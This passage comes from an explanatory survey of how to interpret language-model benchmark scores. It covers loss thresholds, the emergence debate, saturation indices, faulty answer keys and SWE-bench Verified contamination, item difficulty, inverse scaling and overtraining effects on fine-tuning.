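In three large training runs by Du and colleagues, scores on eight of twelve benchmarks improved from the start. On the other four (MMLU, the Chinese exam collection C-Eval, GSM8K and a Chinese translation of GSM8K), all three models stayed at chance until their training loss had fallen to about 2.2, and then improved. Du and colleagues suspect that these four improved later because they are harder. The format cannot fully explain the difference, because scores on RACE, a multiple-choice reading test with a prompt similar to MMLU's, rose from the start. RACE supplies the text that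 contains the answer, while MMLU requires the model to know it.

They also trained 28 smaller models from scratch, with 300 million to 6 billion parameters, on 33 to 500 billion tokens each. Each model had its own complete learning-rate schedule, so none was an unfinished checkpoint. Models with equal loss again had about equal scores, whatever their size and token count. None of the 28 scored clearly above chance on the four hard benchmarks.

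The evidence that models with equal loss perform equally well is broader than the evidence for a threshold, which comes from only three runs. Du and colleagues also found equal performance at equal loss in two other model families, LLaMA and Pythia, with one exception early in the training of the largest LLaMA model. They could not check the threshold in either family, because even the largest Pythia model stays at chance on MMLU and GSM8K, and LLaMA's developers did not release its intermediate checkpoints.

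A threshold has a practical consequence for small models. If a benchmark score rises only when the loss is below η, the usual scaling law gives the number of tokens that a model with N parameters needs:

$$D^{*} = \left(\frac{B}{\eta - E - A/N^{\alpha}}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

Du and colleagues do the corresponding calculation for model size. Suppose that the loss threshold η is 2.2, the unavoidable loss E is 1.7 and the data exponent β is 0.3, and that limited data adds 0.4 to the loss at 100 billion tokens. Limited model size and limited data can then add at most 0.5 between them. If the model's size adds 0.3, the data term has to fall to 0.2, which takes about 1 trillion tokens. If its size adds 0.45, the data term has to fall to 0.05, which takes about 100 trillion. If its size adds 0.5 or more, the benchmark is too hard for the model no matter how many tokens it trains on.

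The value 2.2 applies only to the text and tokenizer that Du and colleagues used. To compare other models, they suggest using a public set of texts and correcting for vocabulary size. OpenAI measures its models on one fixed set, which Cotra and Denain say comes from the company's code. According to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), a summary of Pachocki's article, GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 on this set and GPT-4 about 0.91, and a model at about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics. OpenAI expects more new abilities at about 0.68 to 0.70. These figures link abilities to loss in one company's series of models, without a controlled comparison, and they are on a different scale from 2.2.

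Models with the same loss can also perform differently once developers add reinforcement learning, as Lorica's comparison of GPT-4o and o3 shows. Kaplan therefore recommends using loss to forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining.

### The dispute over sudden abilities

In 2022, Jason Wei and colleagues called abilities "emergent" if they are absent in small models and appear in larger ones. According to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), their definition means that a model performs at random until it reaches a certain scale and then does much better. *Large Language Models and Emergence* (2025) notes that other researchers use the word for any ability that developers did not explicitly train for. Only the sudden rise in the first definition matters for a benchmark curve.

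Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo argued in 2023 that the metric creates the jump in performance. They said that performance improves smoothly and predictably under a continuous measure, but that the same improvement looks sudden under an all-or-nothing measure such as accuracy. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes the mechanism as a hidden score that rises gradually past a fixed threshold. It adds that combining easy and hard questions can also create a misleading jump, so it helps to plot them separately.

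Du and colleagues tested this explanation by rescoring MMLU and C-Eval with two continuous measures. One was the probability of the correct option. The other was the Brier score, which adds up the squared errors of all the predicted probabilities and averages them over N questions:

$$\text{Brier} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\sum_{j}(y_{ij}-\hat{y}_{ij})^2$$

Here ŷ is the predicted probability of an option, and y is 1 for the correct option and 0 for the others. A lower score is better. The probability of the correct option stayed at its chance value until the loss reached the same threshold as before. The Brier score improved earlier, but Du and colleagues argue that this was not progress on the questions. If the correct letters are evenly distributed, a model that always answers A with full confidence scores 1.5, and one that gives every letter a probability of 0.25 scores 0.75. Neither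 has learned anything about the questions, and only a score below 0.75 is better than guessing.

They raise a similar objection to studies that use only the probability of the correct answer's text. That probability can rise smoothly while the probability of the wrong answers rises just as much. In one such study, the probabilities of the correct and wrong answers began to diverge only near the end of training.

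This reply is convincing on the choice of measure. A model that learns only that the answer should be a letter might raise the probability of the correct letter from 0.001 to 0.25, which would improve its log-probability from −6.9 to −1.4 without any knowledge of the subject. But the reply does not refute the 2023 argument for every task, because Du and colleagues rescored only two exam collections. The two sides also partly measure different things. The probability a model gives to a text can improve smoothly even if the model starts to tell that text from the alternatives only late. Schaeffer and colleagues' 2024 study supports this reading, since the Brier score was hardly easier to predict from scale than the relative probability it was calculated from.

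Zhao and colleagues challenge both sides by studying random variation between training runs. At each model size, they trained 200 small models, differing only in random seed, to add numbers of up to 35 digits, then tested them on 40-digit numbers. At many sizes, the results formed two clusters, with some models handling the longer sums and others mostly failing. A researcher who trained one model per size could see a sudden jump or a fairly straight line, depending on the seed. The average over all seeds rose more gradually, as the share of successful models grew. The clusters remained when Zhao and colleagues replaced accuracy with a continuous measure, the largest loss on any token of the answer.

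The same split appeared in the MMLU experiment with 10 percent practice questions, again under a continuous measure. The training losses of those 80 copies, however, formed a single cluster, so copies with nearly the same training loss could differ greatly on MMLU. This is evidence against a strict rule that models with equal loss perform equally, at least near the point where an ability appears.

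It is unclear how often this happens in full pretraining runs. The copies were small and their training was unusual, with reset layers and many test-like questions. Final scores differed much less across the ten full runs that Madaan and colleagues compared, with a standard deviation of about 2 points even on the short COPA test. But those models still scored at chance on letter-choice MMLU, so no split could appear there.

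Other recent work has not settled the dispute. *A Review of Developmental Interpretability in Large Language Models* (2025) cites studies in which jumps persist under continuous measures, and *Agentic Large Language Models* (October 2026) still describes the sudden appearance of such abilities as contested.

The same review describes an analysis of 34 models, where every model with more than one layer changed abruptly after about 2.5 to 5 billion training tokens. That is far too early to explain why MMLU scores start to rise after hundreds of billions of tokens.

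### Testing whether a benchmark is too hard

Developers do not have to settle this dispute to diagnose a benchmark of their own. Four checks are usually enough, starting with the cheapest.

**Comparing the score with chance requires an error bar.** On 1,000 four-option questions, guessing gives 25 percent with a standard error of 1.4 points, so a score has to exceed about 27.7 percent to fall outside the 95 percent interval for guessing. With 100 questions, the threshold is about 33.5 percent. On a free-answer test, a model with no correct answers out of 100 could still have a true success rate of up to 3 percent.

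A single checkpoint above the limit is weak evidence that a model has any ability on the test. A model with no ability has about a 2.5 percent chance of exceeding the limit at each checkpoint, so at least one of 16 independent checkpoints would exceed it in a third of all runs. The error bar also doesn't account for shifts in how a model tends to answer. SmolLM3-3B first passed the five-point mark on PT Hate Speech with a score 7.7 points above chance, but its scores on that test changed by an average of 11 points between checkpoints. Averaging the scores of five neighboring checkpoints is safer, and it cuts independent noise by slightly more than half.

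Developers can rescore the saved answers with a continuous measure. For letter-choice questions, the average relative probability of the correct option works well. With four options and evenly distributed correct letters, a model that ignores the questions averages exactly 0.25, however confident it is. Log-probability is less reliable because a model can improve it to −1.39, the value for four equally likely options, just by becoming less confident. In the worked example, most of the improvement from −2.30 to −1.27 could have come from lower confidence alone. Free-answer tests have no wrong options to compare with, so developers often use bits per byte of the correct answer, which can improve for reasons unrelated to the question.

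The developer should **rerun the benchmark in the cloze format**, keeping the questions, checkpoints and solved examples the same. *From Approximation to Emergence* also recommends varying the prompt and removing the solved examples, because some apparent abilities depend on the model working out the task from those examples.

One check is to test a stronger model, preferably a later checkpoint or a larger model from the same family, because a model from another developer may have trained on similar tests.

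| Result | Most likely meaning |
|---|---|
| Accuracy is at chance, but the relative probability of the correct option is rising above its guessing value | The model is learning, and accuracy is too coarse to show it yet |
| The cloze score is above chance and the letter-choice score is not | The model has some of the knowledge but cannot yet use the letters |
| Every format and measure is at chance, but a stronger model does well | The questions are too hard for this model |
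| Stronger models are at chance as well | The questions are too hard for all of them, or the answer key, prompt or scoring program is faulty |

SmolLM3-3B scored above chance on the Portuguese exams ENEM, BLUEX and OAB only late in training. These exams most likely belong in the third row, although the format may explain part of the delay.

If the continuous measure is rising, a developer can also estimate when accuracy will start to rise. *Finite Certificates for In-Context Determinacy and a Threshold Theory of Emergence* (2026) proposes fitting a curve to the model's confidence before accuracy moves, using it to predict where the rise should start, and comparing the prediction with the result. A jump in the continuous measure itself would be evidence of a real change in the model, but one run is not enough to establish that, because in Zhao and colleagues' experiments changing the random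 seed could turn the jump into a gradual rise.

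## Benchmarks that have no room left to improve

A benchmark score can also flatten well above chance, after the model has learned what it can from the questions. This kind of plateau has three common causes.

| Cause | Test | Result that confirms it |
|---|---|---|
| The model already answers nearly every question correctly | Run the same checkpoints on a harder test of the same ability | Scores on the harder test are still rising |
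| Wrong answer keys or faulty scoring keep the score below 100 percent | Ask experts to recheck the questions that the best models miss, plus a random sample of the others | Most of the misses are faults in the test |
| The model is too small to learn much more from extra tokens | Run a larger model from the same family, trained on the same data | The larger model scores clearly higher |

The random sample is necessary because a model can also gain points by matching an error in the answer key. Rechecking only the answers marked wrong would leave those points in the score.

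Krajewski and colleagues' formula for accuracy shows how a small model's size limits its score. As training continues, the formula's data term approaches zero, so accuracy approaches exp(−A/N^α), where N is the number of parameters and A and α are constants. If A/N^α is 0.5, the model's accuracy cannot exceed 61 percent, however long it trains. A larger model has a higher limit on the same questions, so the benchmark still has room for improvement.

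Whether a benchmark is exhausted therefore depends on the models. *Selecting Open-Weight Language Models for Zero-Shot Intent Classification* (Ganesh, Dozier and Seals, 2026) tested 41 models with 135 million to 9 billion parameters on recognizing what a user wants from a short request. On SNIPS, which has only seven possible answers, 32 of the models scored above 80 percent. BLOOM-7B scored 91.4 percent on SNIPS but averaged 20.8 percent over the whole test suite. On Powerplay11, a set of requests to a fantasy cricket service, the best model reached only 53.7 percent.

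### The saturation index

Ganesh and colleagues call a benchmark saturated when more than half of the models score above 80 percent. That rule is simple, but it ignores whether the remaining differences are larger than the noise. Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, instead compare the best and fifth-best scores on a public leaderboard, s₁ and s₅, with the standard error of the gap between them:

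$$\text{SE}_{\Delta} = \sqrt{\frac{s_1(1-s_1)+s_5(1-s_5)}{\sqrt{n}}}, \qquad S = \exp\left[-\left(\frac{s_1-s_5}{\text{SE}_{\Delta}}\right)^2\right]$$

The index S is 1 when the two scores are equal and approaches 0 as the gap grows. The paper calls values of at least 0.7 high and values of at least 0.9 very high. It divides by the square root of the number of questions, n, where an ordinary standard error would divide by n, so that a few very large benchmarks do not dominate the comparison.

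On MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, the best model scored 99.2 percent and the fifth-best 98.2. With the square root of 500 (22.4) as the divisor, the standard error of the gap is √((0.0079 + 0.0177)/22.4), or 0.034. The gap of 0.010 is 0.30 standard errors, so the index, exp(−0.30²), is about 0.92.

The square root has a large effect. The last two columns below show the same calculation for the paper's five worked examples with every question counted.

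| Benchmark | Questions | Gap (points) | Published standard error (points) | Published index | Standard error with all questions | Index with all questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LiveBench, a regularly updated mix of tasks | 1,000 | 1.1 | 10.3 | 0.99 | 1.8 | 0.70 |
| MATH-500 | 500 | 1.0 | 3.4 | 0.92 | 0.7 | 0.14 |
| LiveCodeBench, programming problems | 1,000 | 3.9 | 7.6 | 0.77 | 1.4 | Below 0.001 |
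| TruthfulQA | 817 | 6.7 | 8.6 | 0.55 | 1.6 | Below 0.001 |
| Humanity's Last Exam, very hard expert questions | 2,500 | 11.4 | 9.3 | 0.22 | 1.3 | Below 0.001 |

Counting all questions moves LiveCodeBench from high saturation to almost none. When Akhtar and colleagues applied this setting to all their benchmarks, the order stayed similar (rank correlation 0.92), but only 18 percent of the benchmarks remained in the same category. The index is therefore useful for ranking benchmarks by how closely the top models cluster, but its cut-offs are a poor basis for deciding that a benchmark is exhausted.

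The categories also fit badly with ordinary significance testing. A gap of 1.96 standard errors, the usual threshold for significance, gives an index of 0.02. By that standard, and using the published standard error, the top models on Humanity's Last Exam would be indistinguishable, although the benchmark's index counts as low saturation.

### Which benchmarks saturate

To find candidates, Akhtar and colleagues went through 61 reports that large developers had published between January 2022 and November 2025, which named 190 benchmarks. They kept text-only benchmarks that appeared in at least five reports and had clear scoring rules and current leaderboards. They then added others from highly cited papers and from searches for underrepresented types, such as multilingual tests. Of the final 60, 29 had high or very high saturation. The researchers tested six hypotheses:

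| Hypothesis | Result |
|---|---|
| Public tests saturate faster than private ones | No clear difference, but only 4 of the 60 were private |
| English-only tests saturate faster than multilingual ones | They were more saturated but also 16 months older on average, which largely explains the difference |
| Tests written by people last longer than synthetic ones | Expert-written tests were less saturated at similar ages, while the synthetic ones were too new to judge |
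| Multiple-choice and similar closed formats saturate faster than free answers | No meaningful difference |
| Older and more popular tests saturate faster | The saturated share was 43 percent for tests under two years old and 55 percent for those over five, and popularity had no significant effect after adjusting for age |
| Tests built from templates saturate faster | No significant difference |

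The age trend was not statistically significant on its own. In a regression that included all the properties, age and the number of questions had the most consistent effects. The effect of the number of questions comes partly from the index's formula, which gives larger tests a smaller standard error. If MATH-500 had 2,000 questions and the same scores, its index would drop from 0.92 to 0.84.

The result on private tests is weak evidence because four benchmarks are too few to rule out a sizable benefit from keeping tests private. Many of the leaderboards also omit new models, so the clustering of older scores may not hold for current models.

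### Clusters below the maximum

Akhtar and colleagues call a benchmark saturated when the top models are statistically indistinguishable and close to the highest attainable score. If the top models are indistinguishable but not close to that score, they call the benchmark stagnant. But their saturation index measures only whether the top models are distinguishable, because it uses the best observed score as the ceiling. LiveBench has an index of 0.99 even though the best models score only about 79 percent.

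*Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (Majumdar, 2026) applied the index to programming, mathematics, question-answering and writing benchmarks. The highly saturated mathematics benchmarks all had nearly perfect top scores. All but one of the writing benchmarks were also highly saturated, but the best scores on most writing benchmarks were well below the maximum.

Majumdar explains this with a limit on how well any model can do from the prompt alone:

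$$R^{*} = \frac{I(X;Y)}{H(Y)}$$

H(Y) is the uncertainty about the desired output before anyone sees the prompt X, and I(X;Y) is the part of that uncertainty the prompt removes. For arithmetic, R* is 1 because the question determines the answer. For a short story, the desired output depends heavily on the reader's taste, so R* is lower, and neither more data nor a larger model can raise it.

The limit follows from the definitions, but the clustering is only suggestive evidence that models have reached it. Scores would also cluster if the models had similar training or the judge were unreliable. Natural Questions and QuAC, two question-answering benchmarks, are also highly saturated well below a perfect score, but old leaderboards could explain that just as well. A developer could check how often human judges agree about the same pieces of writing. If they agree much more often than the models'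 scores would suggest, the models probably still have room to improve.

### How wrong answer keys cap a score

Some benchmarks mark correct answers as wrong. *Are LLMs Better than Reported?* (2024) gives an example from a test of whether a passage supports a statement. The passage calls Hillary Clinton the Democratic nominee for president in 2016, and the statement is "She is the nominee in 2016." The statement was originally labeled as unsupported, but a language model gave a 98 percent probability that the passage supported it, and experts agreed that it did.

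Suppose a share e of the answer keys are wrong. If a model answers a share p of the sound questions correctly and matches the wrong key on a share q of the faulty ones, its score is

$$\text{score} = (1-e)\,p + e\,q$$

A perfect model has p = 1 and q = 0, so it scores 1 − e. Ambiguous questions lower the maximum score less than mislabeled ones do, because a model that chooses between two defensible answers will sometimes pick the one in the answer key.

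An error rate of 6 percent is realistic. Epoch AI, a research group that runs its own tests of AI models, puts the rate for one programming benchmark at 5 to 10 percent in *SWE-bench Verified*. On a 1,000-question test with 60 wrong answer keys, a perfect model would score 94 percent. Suppose model A answers 96 percent of the sound questions correctly, model B answers 99 percent correctly, and neither matches any of the wrong keys. Model A would score 90.2 percent and model B 93.1 percent. A makes four times as many mistakes as B on the sound questions, but it is marked wrong only 1.4 times as often across the whole test.

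The order can also reverse. If A matches 36 of the 60 wrong keys, its score rises to 93.8 and it overtakes B. This could happen if the test was in A's training data or if A learned the same misconception as the person who wrote the key. *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2021) reports a similar effect in ten standard machine-learning test sets. On the mislabeled items, larger models scored higher than smaller ones with the original labels but lower with the corrected ones. With slightly more label errors, researchers would have picked the wrong model.

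Wrong answer keys matter much less when scores are far below the ceiling. With e at 6 percent, a 10-point gain on the questions with correct keys still raises the overall score by about 9.4 points. This error rate can therefore explain a plateau at 93 percent but not one at 60 percent.

Errors in a benchmark can also hide a model's real weaknesses, because developers may blame the last few wrong answers on bad questions. In *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?*, Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues (2025) revised questions from fifteen popular benchmarks to remove as many errors and ambiguities as possible, and called the results "platinum" benchmarks. The best models of the time still failed some elementary-school word problems. MMLU-Redux, a rechecked portion of MMLU, serves the same purpose. Error rates differ between MMLU's subjects, so the ceiling on scores differs too.

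### SWE-bench Verified

SWE-bench Verified shows how faulty scoring and exposure to the test can combine. It consists of 500 real problem reports from 12 open-source Python projects. The model receives a report and the code from before the fix, and must change the code to pass hidden tests. OpenAI released the benchmark in August 2024, after three software engineers had reviewed each of 1,699 candidate problems.

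By February 2026 the best score had risen only from 74.9 to 80.9 percent in six months. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 problems that the company's o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and they found serious faults in 59.4 percent of them:

- **Tests that were too narrow (35.5 percent).** These required details that the report never mentioned. One expected a new function with the exact name `get_annotation`, so many valid solutions failed.
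- **Tests that were too wide (18.8 percent).** These checked for additional behavior. In one case the original fix had solved three problems, but the model received a description of only one.
- **Other faults (5.1 percent).**

The 59.4 percent applies only to problems chosen because a strong model struggled with them. It amounts to about 82 problems, or 16.4 percent of the full benchmark, which is still well above Epoch AI's earlier estimate of 5 to 10 percent. If nobody could solve those 82 without inside knowledge, the highest fair score would be 83.6 percent, and the best models were already close to it.

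Some models had information about the problems that the test did not give them. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. On one of them, the hidden tests required a parameter called `edit_only` that the problem description did not ask for, and the model's written reasoning included the fact that a later version of the software had introduced it. Those 31 problems account for 6.2 points, about as much as the best score improved in six months, although OpenAI does not say how much of that improvement came from exposure.

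OpenAI also used GPT-5 to question three models, including one from Anthropic and one from Google, about each problem. Each model reproduced the original fix or exact details of the description for some problems. GPT-5 was given the solutions and could have leaked them, so another model and then human reviewers checked the strongest cases. This is good evidence that each model had been exposed to some of the problems, but it does not show how many.

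Faulty tests hold scores down, but a model that has seen the benchmark can pass them anyway. A further rise near the ceiling may therefore mean that a model has seen more of the benchmark, which is why OpenAI stopped reporting scores on it. Epoch AI now labels the benchmark "Flawed". The way models are run may also cause a plateau. Epoch AI reports that scores rose significantly in February 2026, when it improved the tools, instructions and token limits it gave to models.

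OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, as a replacement. In July 2026, OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimated that about 30 percent of SWE-Bench Pro's tasks were broken too. OpenAI then withdrew its recommendation, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*.

### Item difficulty and the informative range

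Even a benchmark without faults can measure progress only while some of its questions are near the model's level. Item response theory, a method from educational testing, makes this precise. In its simplest form, a model with ability θ answers a question of difficulty b correctly with probability

$$p = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(\theta-b)}}$$

When ability equals difficulty, p is 50 percent. If the benchmark score S is the average of p over n questions, it rises with ability at the rate

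$$\frac{dS}{d\theta} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} p_i(1-p_i)$$

A question that the model gets right half the time contributes 0.25 to the sum, while one that it gets right 98 percent or 2 percent of the time contributes about 0.02. The formula therefore covers benchmarks that are too easy as well as those that are too hard.

The spread of question difficulty determines how long a benchmark remains useful. The table compares a test whose questions all have difficulty 0 with one whose questions are spread evenly from −4 to 4.

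| Model's ability | Points gained per unit of ability, equal difficulty | Points gained per unit of ability, spread difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 25.0 | 12.0 |
| 2 | 10.5 | 11.0 |
| 4 | 1.8 | 6.2 |

The test with equally difficult questions is twice as sensitive as the test with spread difficulties for a model at its level, but nearly useless for a much better model. Suppose ability rises by one unit with every doubling of the training tokens. Scores on the equal-difficulty test would go from 12 to 88 percent in four doublings, such as from 100 billion to 1.6 trillion tokens, and then gain 10 points over the next two. Scores on the test with spread difficulties would rise more slowly but for longer. On multiple-choice tests, guessing also weakens the signal from hard questions.

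Sun, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Your Benchmark Is an Empirical Measure Over Difficulty*, estimated the difficulty of every question in 25 benchmarks. For most benchmarks, they ran 12 models with 1.7 to 397 billion parameters up to 32 times per question. For tests of agents, which carry out tasks with software tools, they used published results. They then rescaled each benchmark's difficulties to run from 0 to 1 and calculated the average distance the difficulties would have to move to be evenly spread, as well as the largest gap between neighboring difficulties.

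| Benchmark | Questions | Average distance from an even spread | Largest gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| ZebraLogic, logic puzzles | 1,000 | 0.080 | 0.027 |
| MATH-500 | 500 | 0.164 | 0.058 |
| HumanEval | 164 | 0.148 | 0.165 |
| AIME25, competition mathematics | 30 | 0.079 | 0.158 |
| AMC23, competition mathematics | 40 | 0.089 | 0.217 |

Eight of the 25 benchmarks had a gap of at least 0.10. Sun and colleagues prove that if a model improves only on questions within a range of difficulty no wider than the largest gap, the benchmark may not detect the improvement at all, however often a developer repeats the test. If the range is wider than the gap, enough repetitions will reveal the improvement. Small benchmarks naturally have larger gaps, but HumanEval has a larger gap than AIME25, which has only 30 questions.

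The theorem describes the worst case, which may be rare. In the basic item response model that the researchers used to estimate difficulty, any increase in ability raises the chance of success on every question, so progress cannot be confined to a gap. Confining it would require a different pattern of learning, such as picking up a new technique that helps only with medium-hard problems.

The 0-to-1 scale also doesn't show which models a benchmark suits, because the hardest question in an easy test and the hardest in a difficult one are both rated 1. A developer can find this out from the answers saved during a training run. Questions that all checkpoints get right, or all get wrong, don't affect the trend. If only 50 of 1,000 questions change between right and wrong, the score can't move by more than 5 percentage points, even if the model is learning a great deal.

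## Scores that fall as training continues

Some benchmark scores fall while a model's loss keeps improving, a pattern researchers call inverse scaling. It can appear across models of increasing size or across the checkpoints of a single training run. A falling score may mean that the model is getting worse at the task, or that it has started giving nearly every question the same label.

### Four proposed causes

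McKenzie, Lyzhov and colleagues (2023), in *Inverse Scaling*, describe a public contest, the Inverse Scaling Prize, for tasks on which larger models do worse. They received 99 submissions and gave prizes to 11. Crowd workers agreed with the answer keys on at least 98 percent of the examples they checked, so wrong keys cannot explain the declines. McKenzie and colleagues sorted the winning tasks by four likely causes:

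| Likely cause | Example task | Typical mistake |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation of common human errors | Modus Tollens: if John has a pet, it is a dog, and he has no dog. Does it follow that he has no pet? | "No" |
| Preference for memorized text over instructions | Memo Trap: complete "Absence makes the heart grow" so that it ends in "heavy" | "fonder" |
| An easier distractor task | NeQA: is a beagle *not* a type of dog, or not a type of pigeon? | "dog", as if the "not" were missing |
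| Misleading examples in the prompt | Hindsight Neglect: judge whether a bet was wise, after ten examples in which every wise bet won | Judging by the outcome |

A distractor task can push a score below chance. A small model can do neither the distractor task nor the real one, so it scores near chance. A larger model learns the distractor task, which is easier, such as answering the question as if the "not" weren't there, and is then consistently wrong. An even larger model may learn the real task and recover.

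### Declines across model sizes

Many of the contest's declines reversed in larger models. Wei, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Inverse scaling can become U-shaped*, tested Google's PaLM models, the largest of which had 540 billion parameters and about five times the training compute of any contest model. As model size increased, scores fell on four of the eleven tasks, fell and then rose on six, and rose throughout on one. Adding one solved example to the prompt made the four remaining declines flat or U-shaped. Even where scores recovered, the largest PaLM model was still no better than the smallest on several tasks.

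GPT-4, released in 2023, was nearly perfect on Modus Tollens but scored below chance on Memo Trap, where it did worse than every GPT-3 model that McKenzie and colleagues tested.

Newer models still show declines on individual questions. *Brevity Constraints Reverse Performance Hierarchies in Language Models* (2026) reports 115 problems on which larger models from families such as Llama and Qwen do worse than smaller ones. These problems make up 3.9 to 11.3 percent of each benchmark's problems. The paper calls the effect very large, but it measures the effect only on the problems that show it, which exaggerates its size. Some problems in a large set will also favor smaller models by chance.

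*Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* (2025) uses the same term, "inverse scaling", for accuracy that falls as a model reasons for longer. On counting questions with irrelevant details, several Claude models became less accurate with longer reasoning, while OpenAI's o3 stayed nearly perfect. These results don't directly show how scores change as training continues.

### Declines within a training run

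Michaelov and Bergen (2023), in *Emergent Inabilities?*, asked whether scores also fall as one model trains on more tokens. They used the eight Pythia models, which have 70 million to 12 billion parameters and trained on the same 300 billion tokens. They tested eight checkpoints of each, from 4 to 300 billion tokens, on ten of the contest tasks and two multiple-choice versions of TruthfulQA. For each task, they fitted

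$$\text{accuracy} = b_0 + b_1\log N + b_2\log D + b_3\,(\log N \times \log D)$$

where N is the number of parameters and D the number of tokens, both standardized. A negative b₂ means that the score falls with more tokens, and a negative b₃ that it falls faster in larger models.

The table gives the t-value of b₂, which is the estimate divided by its standard error. The last column shows what McKenzie and colleagues saw in Anthropic models at 15 checkpoints, up to 400 billion tokens.

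| Task | Pythia: t-value for tokens | Anthropic models |
|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA, several true answers | −23.9 | Not tested |
| TruthfulQA, one true answer | −11.5 | Not tested |
| Memo Trap | −11.3 | Large models rose, then fell |
| Pattern Match Suppression (break a repeating pattern) | −9.6 | Fell at every size |
| Hindsight Neglect | −4.7 | Fell at every size |
| Modus Tollens | −2.1 | Changed direction several times |
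| NeQA | −0.1 | Fell at every size |
| Resisting Correction (copy a sentence with its mistake) | +5.6 | Most fell, then rose; the largest fell again |

Pythia's scores clearly declined on the first five tasks, and all five declines were steeper in larger models. Michaelov and Bergen saw possible declines on three more tasks, but only in the largest model or models. On one of these, Resisting Correction, the 12-billion-parameter model had been among the best before its score dropped late in training. The regression did not detect this drop because it fits one straight trend to all eight models.

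The t-values overstate the certainty because each regression treats 64 scores from only eight training runs as independent. If those 64 scores contained only as much information as 16 independent ones, the t-value for the first TruthfulQA version would still be about −11, but the one for Hindsight Neglect would shrink to about −2.1 and no longer be significant.

The study also gives little evidence of how common such declines are, because the researchers chose tasks on which larger models were already known to score worse. On ordinary benchmarks, declines over a whole training run seem to be much rarer. Scores on all eleven benchmarks in *ZGCM-1* ended higher than they began. In *EvoLM* (2025), models with 0.5 to 4 billion parameters kept improving up to 320 billion training tokens, though by less and less.

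Recent models can also lose and regain a skill within a short stretch of training. *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training* (Wen, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tracked scores on tasks similar to the contest tasks during the training of OLMo3 and Apertus, two open model families. In one test, the solved examples are sums whose answers happen to be 1, 2 and 3, and the next sum equals 8, but a model that continues the pattern answers 4. OLMo3-32B scored 81 percent at 2.17 trillion tokens, 0 percent at 2.19 trillion and 81.7 percent at 2.21 trillion.

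Ordinary measurement noise does not explain these jumps. Scores on ten common datasets stayed stable over the same training. The jumps also appeared when Wen and colleagues scored probabilities instead of right and wrong answers, and a single further training step hardly changed the probabilities. Merging five checkpoints into one reduced the jumps but did not eliminate them. The researchers suspect that general skills compete with simple copying for limited capacity, and that the most recent training text determines which prevails. A developer who had saved only the first two of those three checkpoints would have reported a collapse.

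A decline in an average over many tasks is more worrying. *Bielik 11B v3* (2026), which describes a model for European languages, reports average scores on Polish and English test suites tracked during training. In its developers' experience, a fall usually points to faulty training data and seldom reverses. The paper doesn't give the number of cases behind this observation, but checking the recently added data takes little effort.

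### What a falling TruthfulQA score means

In Pythia, TruthfulQA scores fell more consistently than scores on any other benchmark. TruthfulQA has 817 questions and, according to *Safetywashing* (2024), is meant to test whether models reproduce common human misconceptions. One question asks what to take for a viral infection. The true answer is to rest and drink fluids, and a false one is to take a full course of antibiotics.

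*HalluLens* (2025) points out that misconceptions are common in training data. As a model gets better at predicting human text, it can therefore start to assign them a higher probability than the truth. Its score then falls because it has become more likely to repeat misconceptions. This is what the benchmark was built to detect, so the decline is no reason to call the benchmark invalid.

The same decline doesn't show that models lost knowledge. The multiple-choice versions compare the probabilities a model assigns to texts, so they can't distinguish a model that has absorbed a falsehood from one that predicts what people tend to write. McKenzie and colleagues cite work in which, after training on human preferences, scores rose with model size instead of falling. That would be surprising if the larger models had not learned the facts.

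Errors in the benchmark could still explain some of the decline. According to *HalluLens*, some reference answers are wrong or outdated, so a model can lose points by learning the correct ones. A developer can check which answers gain probability during training. If they are well-known misconceptions, the benchmark is working as intended, but if the losses are concentrated on questions with doubtful reference answers, those answers need correcting.

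Tucano's TruthfulQA results, which changed direction between model sizes, are weak evidence for either reading.

### Longer pretraining can hurt fine-tuned models

More pretraining can also lower a model's benchmark scores after fine-tuning, even when the base model keeps improving. In *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune*, Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned checkpoints of OLMo-1B to follow instructions, choosing the best learning rate for each. The base model kept improving up to 3 trillion tokens. After fine-tuning, however, the 3-trillion-token checkpoint did about 3 percent worse on AlpacaEval, a test of following instructions, and 2 percent worse on ARC than the 2.3-trillion-token checkpoint. It was no better than the 1.5-trillion-token one. OLMo-7B showed no such decline up to 3 trillion tokens.

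Their explanation is that longer training makes the parameters more fragile. Watts, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Sharpness-Aware Pretraining Mitigates Catastrophic Forgetting*, express the idea with an approximation. If fine-tuning changes the parameters by Δ, the loss on the original kind of text rises by about

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\,\lVert\Delta\rVert^2\,\kappa$$

where κ, the curvature, measures how sharply the loss bends upwards in that direction. If κ grows quickly enough during pretraining, the added damage outweighs the improvement in the base model. Springer and colleagues saw this in models with 15 to 90 million parameters. Random changes of a fixed size did more harm the longer a model had trained.

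Rofin, Varre and Flammarion (2026) argue in *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining* that the falling learning rate drives much of this effect, rather than the token count alone. In SmolLM3-3B, the model used to re-examine the Portuguese benchmarks, a measure of fragility stayed flat while the learning rate was constant. When the rate fell, both that measure and the damage from fine-tuning jumped. Rofin and colleagues acknowledge that this evidence is correlational.

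The small controlled runs by Springer and colleagues complicate that reply. All of them ended with a learning rate of zero, and fragility still grew with the number of tokens. But longer runs on this schedule also spend more steps at low learning rates, so it is still hard to tell whether the fragility comes from the extra tokens or from the extra steps at low rates.

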